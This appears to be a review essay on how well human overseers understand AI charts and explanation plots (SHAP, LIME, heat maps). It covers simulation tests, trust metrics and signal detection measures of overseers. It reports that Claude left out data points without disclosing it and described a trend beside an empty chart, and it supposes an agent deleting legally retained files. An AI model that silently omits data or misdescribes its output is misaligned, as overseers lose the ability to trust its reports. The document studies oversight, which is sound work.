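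Two participants could get opposite trends from the same data if one used yearly averages and the other used yearly totals. Suppose 10 films came out in one year and grossed an average of $40 million each, and 30 films came out a decade later and grossed an average of $30 million each. The average fell by a quarter, while the total more than doubled, from $400 million to $900 million.

Both charts would be faithful to the data, and both readers could read them exactly as drawn. But a reader can easily mistake a total for an average, or an average for a total, if the AI does not say how it combined the figures. The same ambiguity can spoil a test. "Did film earnings rise?" has two defensible answers here, so the question has to specify total or average earnings.

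Lee and colleagues also gave the participants' 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither model produced an unusable chart, while ChatGPT had produced four from the same requests. Design flaws averaged 0.72 per chart for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT. But Claude frequently left out data points without disclosing it, and in one reply it described a "strong downward slope" beside an empty chart. An overseer would notice the empty chart, but missing points are much harder to notice because the rest of the chart can look clean. If newer models continue in this direction, visible flaws will become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that people can find only by comparing the chart with the data.

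The study is limited as evidence about overseers because it had only 20 participants, most of them students with nothing at stake. It had no control group that made charts without AI, so it cannot show that ChatGPT made people's conclusions worse. Participants also had no deadline, and having one would probably have made them check even less, though professional overseers might check more than these novices did.

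### Explanation plots

Explanation plots can go wrong in more ways than data charts. A method such as SHAP or LIME computes scores for the model's input features, software plots the scores, and a reader interprets the plot as evidence about the model. The scores may misrepresent the model, the plot may misrepresent the scores, and the reader may misunderstand either.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is an early and still useful study of these problems. The researchers first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000. Some participants had SHAP plots, and others had plots of a generalized additive model, which is easier to draw because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the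 age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

Four of the 11 participants noticed something was off about age 38. One of the others said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of six planted or built-in problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half the participants plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. This made no detectable difference to how accurately people read the plots, because answers were marked against what the plots showed. One question asked for the third most important feature "according to the explanation system", so a person who correctly read a nonsensical plot got full marks.

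The rearranged plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so many of them probably sensed a problem. But few voiced any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and the rearrangement had no detectable effect on how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all versions, about two thirds considered it ready. Data scientists usually want a model to be ready, which may have influenced their judgement.

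Most participants also could not explain the scale of the plots. For the plot that explains a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described what the scores meant, and about 55% did not understand them at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

Readers can easily mistake a SHAP score for a change in percentage points. For models that predict a probability p, the scores are often in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so bars of the same length can represent different changes in probability. Suppose a loan plot gives low income a score of +0.8 towards refusal. A reader might think that low income raised the chance of refusal by 80 percentage points. If the chance was 25% without that score, adding 0.8 to the log-odds raises it to about 43%, an increase of 18 points. If the chance was 5%, the same score raises it to about 10%, an increase of about 5 points.

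Plot labels can also be misplaced by accident. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), SHAP and LIME plots in languages written from right to left can have misaligned labels and separated letters, even though the underlying scores are correct. If a label ends up beside the wrong bar, the reader sees much the same thing as the people shown the rearranged plots. Testers would catch this fault only if they based the answer key on the scores rather than the picture.

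Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran a larger and more recent test in which 438 people, mostly non-experts, each saw one of six kinds of plot about a loan model. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. LIME bar charts had the highest average score (41.2), followed by two kinds of SHAP plot (39.7 and 38.7) and a coloured table called ELI5 (36.3). Scores were much lower for ceteris-paribus profiles (23.9), which plot how the output would change if one input changed, and Anchors (23.0), which gives a rule sufficient for the model's decision.

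The low scores show that people struggle to work out the size and direction of an input's influence when a plot does not display them directly. This does not mean that LIME gives people the best understanding of a model. The researchers sensibly used the same SHAP-based ordering and contribution values for every plot, so that only the design varied. But as a result, the test measures how well people read the display, and it favours displays that print the answers to its questions. A ceteris-paribus profile could help someone predict what would happen if an applicant worked ten more hours a week, but the test had no questions about this.

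A reader can understand a faithful explanation plot and still be wrong about the model. For example, a model might refuse a loan only when an applicant has both a low income and a short employment history. If half of all applicants have a low income, half have a short history, and the two are unrelated, the model refuses a quarter of applicants. For an applicant with both problems, the output is 1 (refuse), which is 0.75 above the average of 0.25. SHAP divides this difference equally and draws two bars of 0.375.

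Fixing the applicant's low income would lower the model's output from 1 to 0, because the model refuses only people with both problems. A reader of this plot could reasonably expect the output to fall only to 0.625, because the bars show how SHAP divided credit for the output between the two inputs but not how the inputs interact. A test could catch this mistake by asking what the model would do after a pay rise and marking answers against the model's actual output. Asking which input matters more, and marking answers against the plot, would miss it.

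Small studies suggest that interactions between inputs are hard to understand even for specialists. In *XALIGN* (2026), all participants could see which inputs were important but found it harder to work out why the model had made a particular prediction. *FINCH* (2025) tested plots designed to show interactions on people experienced in machine learning, nearly all of whom already knew the standard plots. All struggled with the interaction display, though three eventually felt they understood it. One also mistakenly thought a display of uncertainty was about the model's prediction. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), where experts discussed explanations in the context of European data protection law, one participant found that SHAP plots made the model understandable, while two others thought the plots might mislead. These findings are mostly opinions and observations, so they provide little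 evidence of how common such misreadings are.

SHAP and LIME can disagree, which is a further problem with using their scores as the answer key. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that the two methods rest on different assumptions and may explain the same prediction differently even if both are faithful. Methods that rely on random sampling can also give different results when run twice on the same case. An overseer who correctly reads a LIME plot could fail a test whose key came from SHAP. Testers can avoid choosing between the methods by changing an input and recording what the model does.

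Bove and colleagues separate system failures from user failures, much as the four cases do, and recommend checking that an explanation is faithful before testing it on people. That seems right, since a low score could otherwise result from either an unfaithful explanation or a user's misreading. They also count a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction as a failure, which is too strict for oversight. If a plot correctly shows that a model refused a loan because of a mistyped date of birth, it gives the overseer the information she needs to catch the error.

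Studies of heat maps raise the same question about where the answer key comes from. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports a study in which 43 people tried to name the object in images with parts hidden according to a heat map. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method, 91.7% with Grad-CAM, and 81.6% and 85.6% with two other methods. The paper calls this forward simulation, which normally means predicting what an AI will output, but here the correct answer was the object in the picture. If the visible part of an image shows a dog's ears, a person will say "dog" whether or not the model did. The results show that the highlighted regions contain recognisable parts of the object. To test whether people understand the model, the researchers would have to include images that the model gets wrong and ask people what it answered.

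## Tests of whether readers can predict what the AI will do

In a forward simulation task, a person sees an input and predicts what the AI will output. The correct answer is whatever the AI actually outputs. The rationale is that someone who understands how a system decides should be able to predict its decision in a new case. Overseers rarely make such predictions at work, because they can normally see the output already.

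### The two tests step by step

A forward simulation test for a loan model could work like this:

1. Readers study a set of training cases. Each one shows an application, the model's decision, and a plot that explains the decision.
2. The testers present new applications and withhold both the decision and the plot.
3. Readers predict whether the model approved or refused each application.
4. The testers count how many predictions match the model's decisions.
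5. A comparison group goes through the same steps without ever seeing a plot.

In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an application, the decision and the explanation, and then predicts what the model would decide if some detail were different. The earlier question about what a loan model would do after a pay rise is an example. The explanation can stay on the screen because it explains the original decision rather than the one the reader has to predict. The comparison group sees the original application and decision but no explanation.

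In both tests, the result of interest is a difference:

effect of the explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

If readers who saw the plots predict 72% of decisions correctly and the comparison group predicts 65%, the effect is 7 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation misled people.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied this measure to the written reasons that language models give for their answers. A typical item might pair a model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" with the same question about a sports car. The explanations improved predictions by people and by AI judges that stood in for people. But the size of the gain depended on how the researchers changed the questions and how well the predictor did without explanations. The weaker of two AI judges gained about 30 points on average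 and the stronger one about 15, because the stronger one had less room to improve. Effects from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless their baselines are similar.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

Some explanations reveal the output they explain, a problem known as answer leakage. A LIME explanation can include the predicted probability, which lets a reader predict the decision without understanding the model. Bars that show how far each input pushed the decision towards approval or refusal reveal nearly as much, because the reader can add them up.

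*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested how well 335 participants could predict how an AI model would classify wines, people's incomes or types of forest from five inputs. In each of two sessions, participants studied ten training cases, then predicted 18 cases with an explanation in view and 18 without one. Some participants saw signed bars, which show the direction of each input's influence as well as its size. A comparison group saw no bars.

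| Task | Signed bars in view at the test | Signed bars in training only | No bars at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Wine quality | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |
| Forest type | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |

On the forest task, the bars appear to have raised people's scores by 37 points while they were visible, but not at all once they were removed. People had added up the bars without learning anything about the model that they could use later.

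On the other two tasks, people who had trained with signed bars did better without them than the comparison group did, but chance could explain both differences. The paper's main text reports a general trend that training with explanations led to significantly better predictions afterwards, but only one of the six comparisons tested in its appendix supports this, the one for people who trained on the wine task with unsigned bars. The comparison group probably had only about 16 people per task, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

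Leakage also makes some high scores hard to interpret. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) studied explanations of large errors in sales forecasts for a Dutch retailer. Each explanation was a table that listed the value of every important input, the range that would have produced a reasonable forecast, and whether sales rise or fall as the input increases. With these tables, people correctly answered 81.1% of questions about the model's predictions, across forward and counterfactual simulation. But someone asked how to change an input to lower the forecast can look up the direction in the table. The 81.1% also doesn't show how much the tables helped, because it measures accuracy with them rather than the improvement over accuracy without them.

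Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided leakage by keeping the explained cases separate from the test cases. In their forward test, readers saw explanations only while studying the training cases. In their counterfactual test, readers saw explanations of the original cases but not of the changed ones.

### When readers predict the right answer instead of the AI's

Suppose a loan model is right in 90% of cases, and a loan officer always knows which applicants will repay. If she is asked to predict the model's answers, she can ignore the explanation, give the right answer every time, and still match the model in 90% of cases. Her high score would reflect her knowledge of loans and would not show that she understands the model.

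The same thing happens with readers who know less. Let q be the share of cases in which the reader knows the right answer, and r the share in which the AI is right. On a question with two possible answers, the reader matches the AI when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected score is

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

With q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. With r = 0.5, it gives 0.5 for every value of q, so knowing the subject no longer helps.

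This is why Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases by the AI's correctness, using equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. In the counterfactual test, a reader can take a similar shortcut by repeating the AI's original answer, so Hase and Bansal chose changes to the input that had a 50% chance of leaving the model's prediction the same.

Balancing the AI's right and wrong answers only partly solves the problem, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Suppose a reader knows the right answer in 95% of the cases the AI gets right, but in only 60% of those it gets wrong. Her answers then match the AI's in 95% of the half it gets right and 40% of the half it gets wrong, an average of 67.5%. Testers therefore still need a comparison group, whose members would also benefit from sharing the AI's mistakes.

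A balanced score can also differ from a person's accuracy in ordinary use. Someone who predicts 80% of the AI's correct decisions and 40% of its wrong ones scores 60% on a balanced test, but would score 76% in ordinary use if the AI is right 90% of the time. Testers should therefore report accuracy on correct and wrong decisions separately. Balancing a test also takes more work as AI systems improve. If a system errs in 2% of cases, testers have to check about 800 cases to find 16 errors.

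Instructions are a simpler but weaker way to keep participants from giving their own answers. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, but someone who has no idea what the AI will do may still fall back on what they know. Many of the questions tested general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and most people can predict how a competent model will answer that. Replacing human readers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations.

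### Two studies that found little or no gain

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One AI model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged whether people earned more than $50,000. Participants made predictions, saw one of five types of explanation, and then made predictions for the same cases again.

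Only two results were clearly positive. LIME improved predictions about income by 11 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 20. Explanations that compared a case with a similar known one improved counterfactual predictions by 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 18. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would be expected to make about one look significant. But most intervals extended about 8 to 12 points either side of the estimate, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

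One of the film reviews shows why an explanation may not help people predict what the model will do. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When the researchers changed three of its words, including "bittersweet", the model rated it as negative. One type of explanation had identified "bittersweet" as sufficient for the positive rating, which was true but no help in predicting the rating once that word was gone. After seeing explanations of various types, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change.

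Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations alone. In the forward test, however, some of the improvement could have come from studying the same training cases a second time. A group that studied them twice without explanations would have shown how much the repetition helped.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) included groups that never saw explanations. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and people rarely know the right answer. They get about 60% right, while the two AI models in the study got 88% and 90%. The 173 participants predicted the model's verdict on each review, then edited the text and watched the model's confidence change. During training, some groups also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model most.

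None of the explanations clearly improved predictions. For the more complex model, the group without explanations predicted 57.1% of verdicts correctly, and the groups with explanations predicted between 55.7% and 60.5%. By the formula above, someone who judges reviews with 60% accuracy and ignores the model would agree about 58% of the time with a model that is 90% accurate. Participants may therefore have been judging the reviews themselves rather than predicting the model's verdicts.

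Some of them had still learned something about how to change the model's verdicts. In the test phase, participants tried to edit reviews so that the model reversed its verdict, this time without highlights. One group had trained with highlights and a list of 40 telltale words, both taken from a simpler model that imitated the complex one. This group reversed 31.6% of verdicts, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations, even though its predictions were no better. Someone who knows a few words that push the model towards "fake" can change some verdicts without being able to predict how all the words in a new review will add up.

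Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But they are not outliers, since Rong and colleagues found mixed effects on tested understanding across the user studies they surveyed.

### How correct an explanation has to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people explanations with a known amount of error to separate the effect of unfaithful explanations from readers' own difficulties. They preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting any data.

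The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one class A or class B. Every curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heat map marked the part of the curve that determined the label but did not indicate whether it was a peak or a valley, so it could stay in view during the test without revealing the answer. The curves had no real-world meaning, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject.

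The AI was simulated and always labelled the curves correctly, so the researchers knew where a correct heat map should highlight. For some groups, they shifted the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. Participants completed 20 training trials, in which they learned the AI's label after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without this feedback.

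| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points (two more errors in 20 trials) between 70% and 55%, probably because accuracy had little further to fall. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. The heat maps seem to lose most of their value between 100% and 70% correctness, but the study does not show at what point.

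Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases, which someone guessing at random would do about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed close to chance. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, so an average of 69% describes individual readers poorly. Testers also need more than 20 cases to judge individuals with middling scores, since someone guessing at random gets 13 or more right about 13% of the time.

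People who predicted the AI well could not always state the rule it used. Of the 23 who did, only 12 mentioned peaks or valleys when they described what the AI was using. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, so this doesn't prove that they misunderstood. But an overseer who has to justify blocking a release needs to state the rule.

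Every group saw a heat map, so the study cannot show whether a heat map that is 70% correct is worse than none. The heat map may have distracted people from the right part of the curve, or it may have been useless.

### What readers do with an explanation

A correct explanation evidently helps some readers and not others, and one reason may be that they use it differently. Before their main study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's decisions. They identified four strategies:

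- Add up the influences for and against each answer. If the bars have no signs, the reader has to work out the directions from earlier cases.
- Look at the inputs with the longest bars and recall earlier cases with similar values for those inputs.
- Focus on a few inputs that seem to matter in general, and ignore the explanation.
- Compare the pattern of bars with earlier patterns, and ignore the values of the inputs. This is a mistake, because the importance of an input depends on its value.

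The researchers turned each strategy into a computer model of a reader with imperfect memory. In this model, an earlier case counts for more if it resembles the new one and if the reader saw it recently:

weight = exp(−αd) / √t

Here d is the distance between the two cases, t is the time since the reader saw the earlier one, and α controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The probability that the reader gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose α is 20 and a reader remembers two wines, one that the AI labelled type 1 (d = 0.1, t = 1) and one that it labelled type 2 (d = 0.05, t = 4). Their weights are 0.135 and 0.184, so the probability that the reader answers "type 2" is about 58%.

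Rawshan and colleagues then looked for the strategy that best fit each participant's answers in the main study. When participants could see unsigned bars, 37–39% added up influences, 18–37% recalled cases that were similar on the most important inputs, and 22–35% ignored the explanation. Only 3–7% matched patterns of bars. Adding up influences worked best. About 14% of participants overall seemed to answer at random.

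When readers could see signed bars, everyone who was not answering at random added them up. When the bars disappeared, only 32–65% kept adding them up from memory, and the others went back to a few favourite inputs. This fits the leakage on the forest task. In simulations with the fitted models, readers who could see signed bars also did about as well after one training case as after 13, as expected if they were reading the answer off the bars.

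These shares are rough estimates, because the researchers inferred each strategy from 18 two-choice answers, and different strategies often lead to the same answer. The simulated readers' average accuracy closely tracked that of real people (a correlation of 0.99), but the researchers had set the mix of strategies and the memory settings to match those same people. For signed bars, a small neural network fitted people's answers better than the simulated readers did, on a standard measure that penalises complexity. The strategies are a plausible account of how people reason, and they can help a tester distinguish readers who ignore explanations from those who misuse them.

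### Prediction as a minimum requirement

Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict an AI's decisions a minimal requirement. They argue that explanations that cannot give people this ability in a simple, controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Rawshan and colleagues consider this ability a prerequisite for people and AI to work together effectively.

The argument is reasonable, but the editing results from Arora and colleagues are a partial exception. People who predicted the model no better than others had still learned how to change its verdicts. An overseer might know that one type of request makes an agent behave badly but be unable to predict how it will handle most other requests. A low prediction score is a good reason to doubt that an explanation works, but it does not prove that readers have learned nothing useful.

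The more serious objection is that a person can predict an AI well without knowing when it is wrong. Suppose an agent deletes every file that nobody has opened for 90 days. An overseer who works out this rule will correctly predict what the agent does in all 20 test cases. But if she does not know that the company is legally required to keep some of those files, she will not recognise that deleting them is a mistake.

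*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) treats knowing when a model is likely to be correct as part of understanding its behavior. Baer and colleagues could not measure this in their experiment because their simulated AI was never wrong. Arora and colleagues also describe a study of property-price models by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could predict what a model with two inputs would do but could not correct its mistakes.

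The objection is right, because recognising an error requires knowing what the AI should do as well as what it will do. Testers could measure both by asking people what the AI will decide in each case and what the right decision is. Someone who answers both correctly in a case that the AI gets wrong has identified the error in advance. With two possible decisions, someone guessing both answers at random would do this in a quarter of such cases.

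## How tested understanding differs from feeling informed and from deciding well

Asking people how well they understand is much easier than building a prediction test, but it measures perceived understanding. Employers mostly want overseers to decide well, accepting good outputs and stopping bad ones. A display can make readers feel better informed without improving their answers on a comprehension test, and better answers don't always lead to better decisions.

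### Ratings of understanding

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on perceived understanding with 128 people. Each person saw seven explanation plots twice, once alone and once beside a text explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The plots came from settings such as credit risk, heart attacks, bike rental and faulty circuit boards. Some people saw all seven without the text first, and the others started with the text.

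After each plot, participants rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I understand how the model works", and the other was about trust in the model's prediction. With the text, the average rating for understanding rose by 0.35, from 3.61 to 3.96 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.43). An increase of that size would result if 35 of every 100 ratings moved up by one point. The average rating for trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, an increase of 0.26 before rounding.

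The effect on perceived understanding looks solid. It appeared in all seven scenarios and in an earlier sample of 63 people who read texts by an older model. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but their results were nearly the same as those of the full group.

None of this shows that anyone understood more, because the ratings have no right answers. Suppose the text beside a heat map had said that yellow marks the regions the model ignored, when it actually marks the regions that counted most. A participant who believed this might well have raised her rating of her understanding to a 5, just as she might after a correct explanation, even though she was wrong about the model.

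Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their findings fit two explanations. The text may have helped people understand the plots, or it may have created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. For high-stakes settings, they recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of how people act on the AI's output. Yet their first recommendation to designers is to pair technical plots with this kind of text, which goes further than ratings can justify.

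The circuit board scenario had the largest increase in perceived understanding of the seven (0.53), but people may have been rating how reassured they felt. Its text runs to about 200 words and ends by reporting that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy in an earlier study, because the researchers had told the model to include such improvements. That result gives people a reason to trust the heat map but doesn't explain how the model works.

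They also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, an increase that could be due to chance. Either they skimmed the text or they spent less time on the plot.

A further analysis estimated how much of the added trust came through perceived understanding. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each additional point of perceived understanding was associated with 0.682 more points of trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.239 points, nearly all of the 0.255-point rise in trust. But people gave both ratings right after seeing the same plot, so anyone who simply liked the text would probably have rated both higher. As the paper notes, this analysis can't establish that feeling informed caused the trust.

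Another problem is that some rating statements ask about two things at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, asked people and language models to rate "I understand this explanation, which thereby aids in my decision-making". Someone who understood an explanation but found it useless could not answer accurately. However, the researchers also asked for a prediction about each case, so they could compare the ratings with results.

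### Ratings after a test

Psychologists knew long before explainable AI that people overrate their understanding. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after having to explain them. Later studies found the same illusion with bicycles and voting. The illusion is weaker for plain facts such as the names of capitals, probably because people know what a complete answer looks like.

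Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in readers of SHAP explanations. Participants without technical training played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of the risk of default and shading that showed how much each detail contributed to the prediction. The researchers guided 40 people through the study in person, then ran it online with 107 others. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested them on it.

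Chromik and colleagues had expected this for two reasons. Readers may turn a few cases into a general rule and notice the exceptions only when they have to spell the rule out. They may also think that knowing which inputs matter is the same as knowing how the inputs combine. Readers who think this would misjudge the loan model that refuses only applicants with both a low income and a short employment history.

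A fall in ratings does not prove that the first ratings were too high, because hard questions can discourage people who understood reasonably well. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, also describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified view when something contradicts it. A person who uses such arguments could fail a test and remain confident. To find out who is overconfident, researchers have to compare each person's rating with their test score.

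Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, measured both tested understanding and people's own sense of how well they understood. A language model spent up to 15 minutes teaching each of 277 people about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. The model was told simply to explain the topic to some people, and to keep checking what the others understood and adapt to it. People's ratings of their own comprehension rose from about 2.5 to about 3.8 out of 5 under both sets of instructions.

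People noticed that the second version was more responsive, rating it 4.1 for this, compared with 3.7 for the plain first version. But they did not learn measurably more from it. On a 14-question test, they averaged 74.6% with the second version and 75.1% with the first. They took the test only at the end, so nobody knows how much of that 75% they already knew, or whether the rise in their ratings matched what they learned.

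The topics also ranked differently by self-rating than by test score. People who learned about Quarto rated their comprehension at about 3.9 but got about 63% right on five questions that asked them to apply what they had learned. Those who learned about black holes rated theirs at about 3.6 and got about 75% right. The Quarto questions may have been harder, but if so, the learners' ratings did not reflect it.

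### Scoring decisions

Trust ratings have the same weakness as ratings of understanding, and one of their own: more trust is an improvement only when the AI deserves it. Researchers therefore also look at whether people accept the AI's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. Four fractions are common:

- appropriate trust = (right AI answers accepted + wrong AI answers rejected) / all cases
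- over-trust = wrong AI answers accepted / all wrong AI answers
- under-trust = right AI answers rejected / all right AI answers
- error correction = wrong AI answers replaced with the right answer / all wrong AI answers

Suppose an AI is right in 10 of 15 cases. An overseer accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 3 of the 5 wrong ones. She rejects the other 2 wrong answers and finds the right answer for one of them. Her appropriate trust is 73% (11 of 15 cases), her over-trust is 60% (3 of 5 wrong answers), her under-trust is 10% (1 of 10 right answers) and her error correction is 20% (1 of 5 wrong answers).

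A colleague who accepts everything has an appropriate trust of 67%, which looks only slightly worse even though he catches no errors. If the AI were right in 98% of cases, he would score 98%. Appropriate trust is therefore a poor measure of how well someone oversees a system that is rarely wrong, and studies have to report over-trust and under-trust beside it.

The names are also slightly misleading, because the fractions measure only what people do, not why. For example, someone who makes the same mistake as the AI without relying on it counts as over-trusting, and someone who solves the problem before looking at the AI's reasoning counts as having corrected an error. These coincidences matter less when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, since they should be about equally common in each.

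### Graphs that help and graphs that hurt

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used these fractions to compare two ways of showing a language model's reasoning. One was ordinary text with headings and bullet points. The other was an argument map, a graph with premises and conclusions as nodes and coloured lines showing which statements support or contradict others. Both contained the same reasoning, but the graph shortened each statement to a few words and showed the full wording when the reader pointed at it.

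The 204 participants solved 15 puzzles each. About half had verbal puzzles, such as using a list of someone's other activities that day to work out when he could have visited a park. The rest had visual puzzles, in which they looked for the pattern in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, participants gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning as a graph or as text, and then gave a final answer. In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the AI argued for a wrong answer.

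The table gives the change when people saw graphs instead of text.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 points | +11 points (unclear) |
| Error correction | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Under-trust | +3 points (unclear) | +18.6 points |
| Appropriate trust | +3 points (unclear) | −16.5 points |
| Rated satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |

Chance could explain the three changes marked "unclear", which follow by arithmetic from the paper's other results.

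On verbal puzzles, graphs helped people resist and correct the AI's mistakes. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. On visual puzzles, graphs did harm at both levels of difficulty.

People preferred the worse format for both kinds of puzzle, so a designer who chose by satisfaction ratings would have picked that one. On verbal puzzles, people found the graphs more demanding and less satisfying than text, and thought they had learned less from them. On visual puzzles, they found the graphs more engaging and more helpful than text, though also more demanding.

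Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the graph fits the task. Each step in a verbal argument can have its own node, so the reader can check the steps one at a time. But a graph about a grid of shapes describes the shapes in words, which the reader has to translate back to check against the picture. Many participants who had visual puzzles asked for highlights on the picture itself, which fits this explanation.

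The researchers also think that the graphs made people with visual puzzles feel they understood, and that this feeling replaced checking. In support of this, people spent 28.2 seconds per puzzle with graphs and 36.7 seconds with text. But false confidence in the AI's reasoning should mainly make people trust the AI too much, and the clearest harm was that people rejected more of the right answers and corrected fewer of the wrong ones. Confusion would explain that at least as well.

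Errors in this study were unusually common and profitable to find. The AI was wrong in a third of the puzzles, and participants earned 70 cents for a correct answer on two of those, compared with 20 cents on every other puzzle. One participant said that after finding an error, they no longer trusted the AI to be right. An overseer who sees one error a month would have less reason to look for the next, so the 14.4 points may not carry over to ordinary work.

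### Discernment and caution

Over-trust can fall because overseers get better at telling bad outputs from good ones, or because they become more suspicious of everything. The Graphionale results contain a hint of the second. With graphs, people who enjoy effortful thinking had a larger drop in over-trust than others, but also a larger rise in under-trust.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each bad output as a signal the overseer should flag. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs she flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs she flags. If accepting an output means not flagging it, the hit rate equals 1 minus over-trust, and the false alarm rate equals under-trust.

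In the standard model, every output arouses some degree of suspicion, and the overseer flags those above a threshold. The suspicion that good outputs arouse follows a bell curve. Bad outputs follow a bell curve of the same width, but further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who cannot tell good from bad has a d′ of 0, whatever her threshold. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c:

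c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

A c of 0 puts the threshold midway between the peaks, and a higher c means she has to be more suspicious before she flags anything.

Suppose one overseer flags 60% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. Her d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and her c is about 0.51. A second overseer flags 40% of bad outputs and 4% of good ones. His d′ is −0.25 + 1.75, or about 1.50, and his c is about 1.00. They are almost equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones, but he misses 60% of the bad outputs and she misses 40%.

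| In 1,000 outputs, 50 of them bad | First overseer | Second overseer | Someone who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs caught | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Bad outputs missed | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Good outputs flagged | 95 | 38 | 0 |
| Appropriate trust | 88.5% | 93.2% | 95% |

The person who approves everything ranks first on appropriate trust. The first of the two overseers misses 10 fewer bad outputs than the second but raises 57 more false alarms, so she is the better choice only if a miss does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

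The best threshold can also be calculated. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(good outputs / bad outputs) / k] / d′

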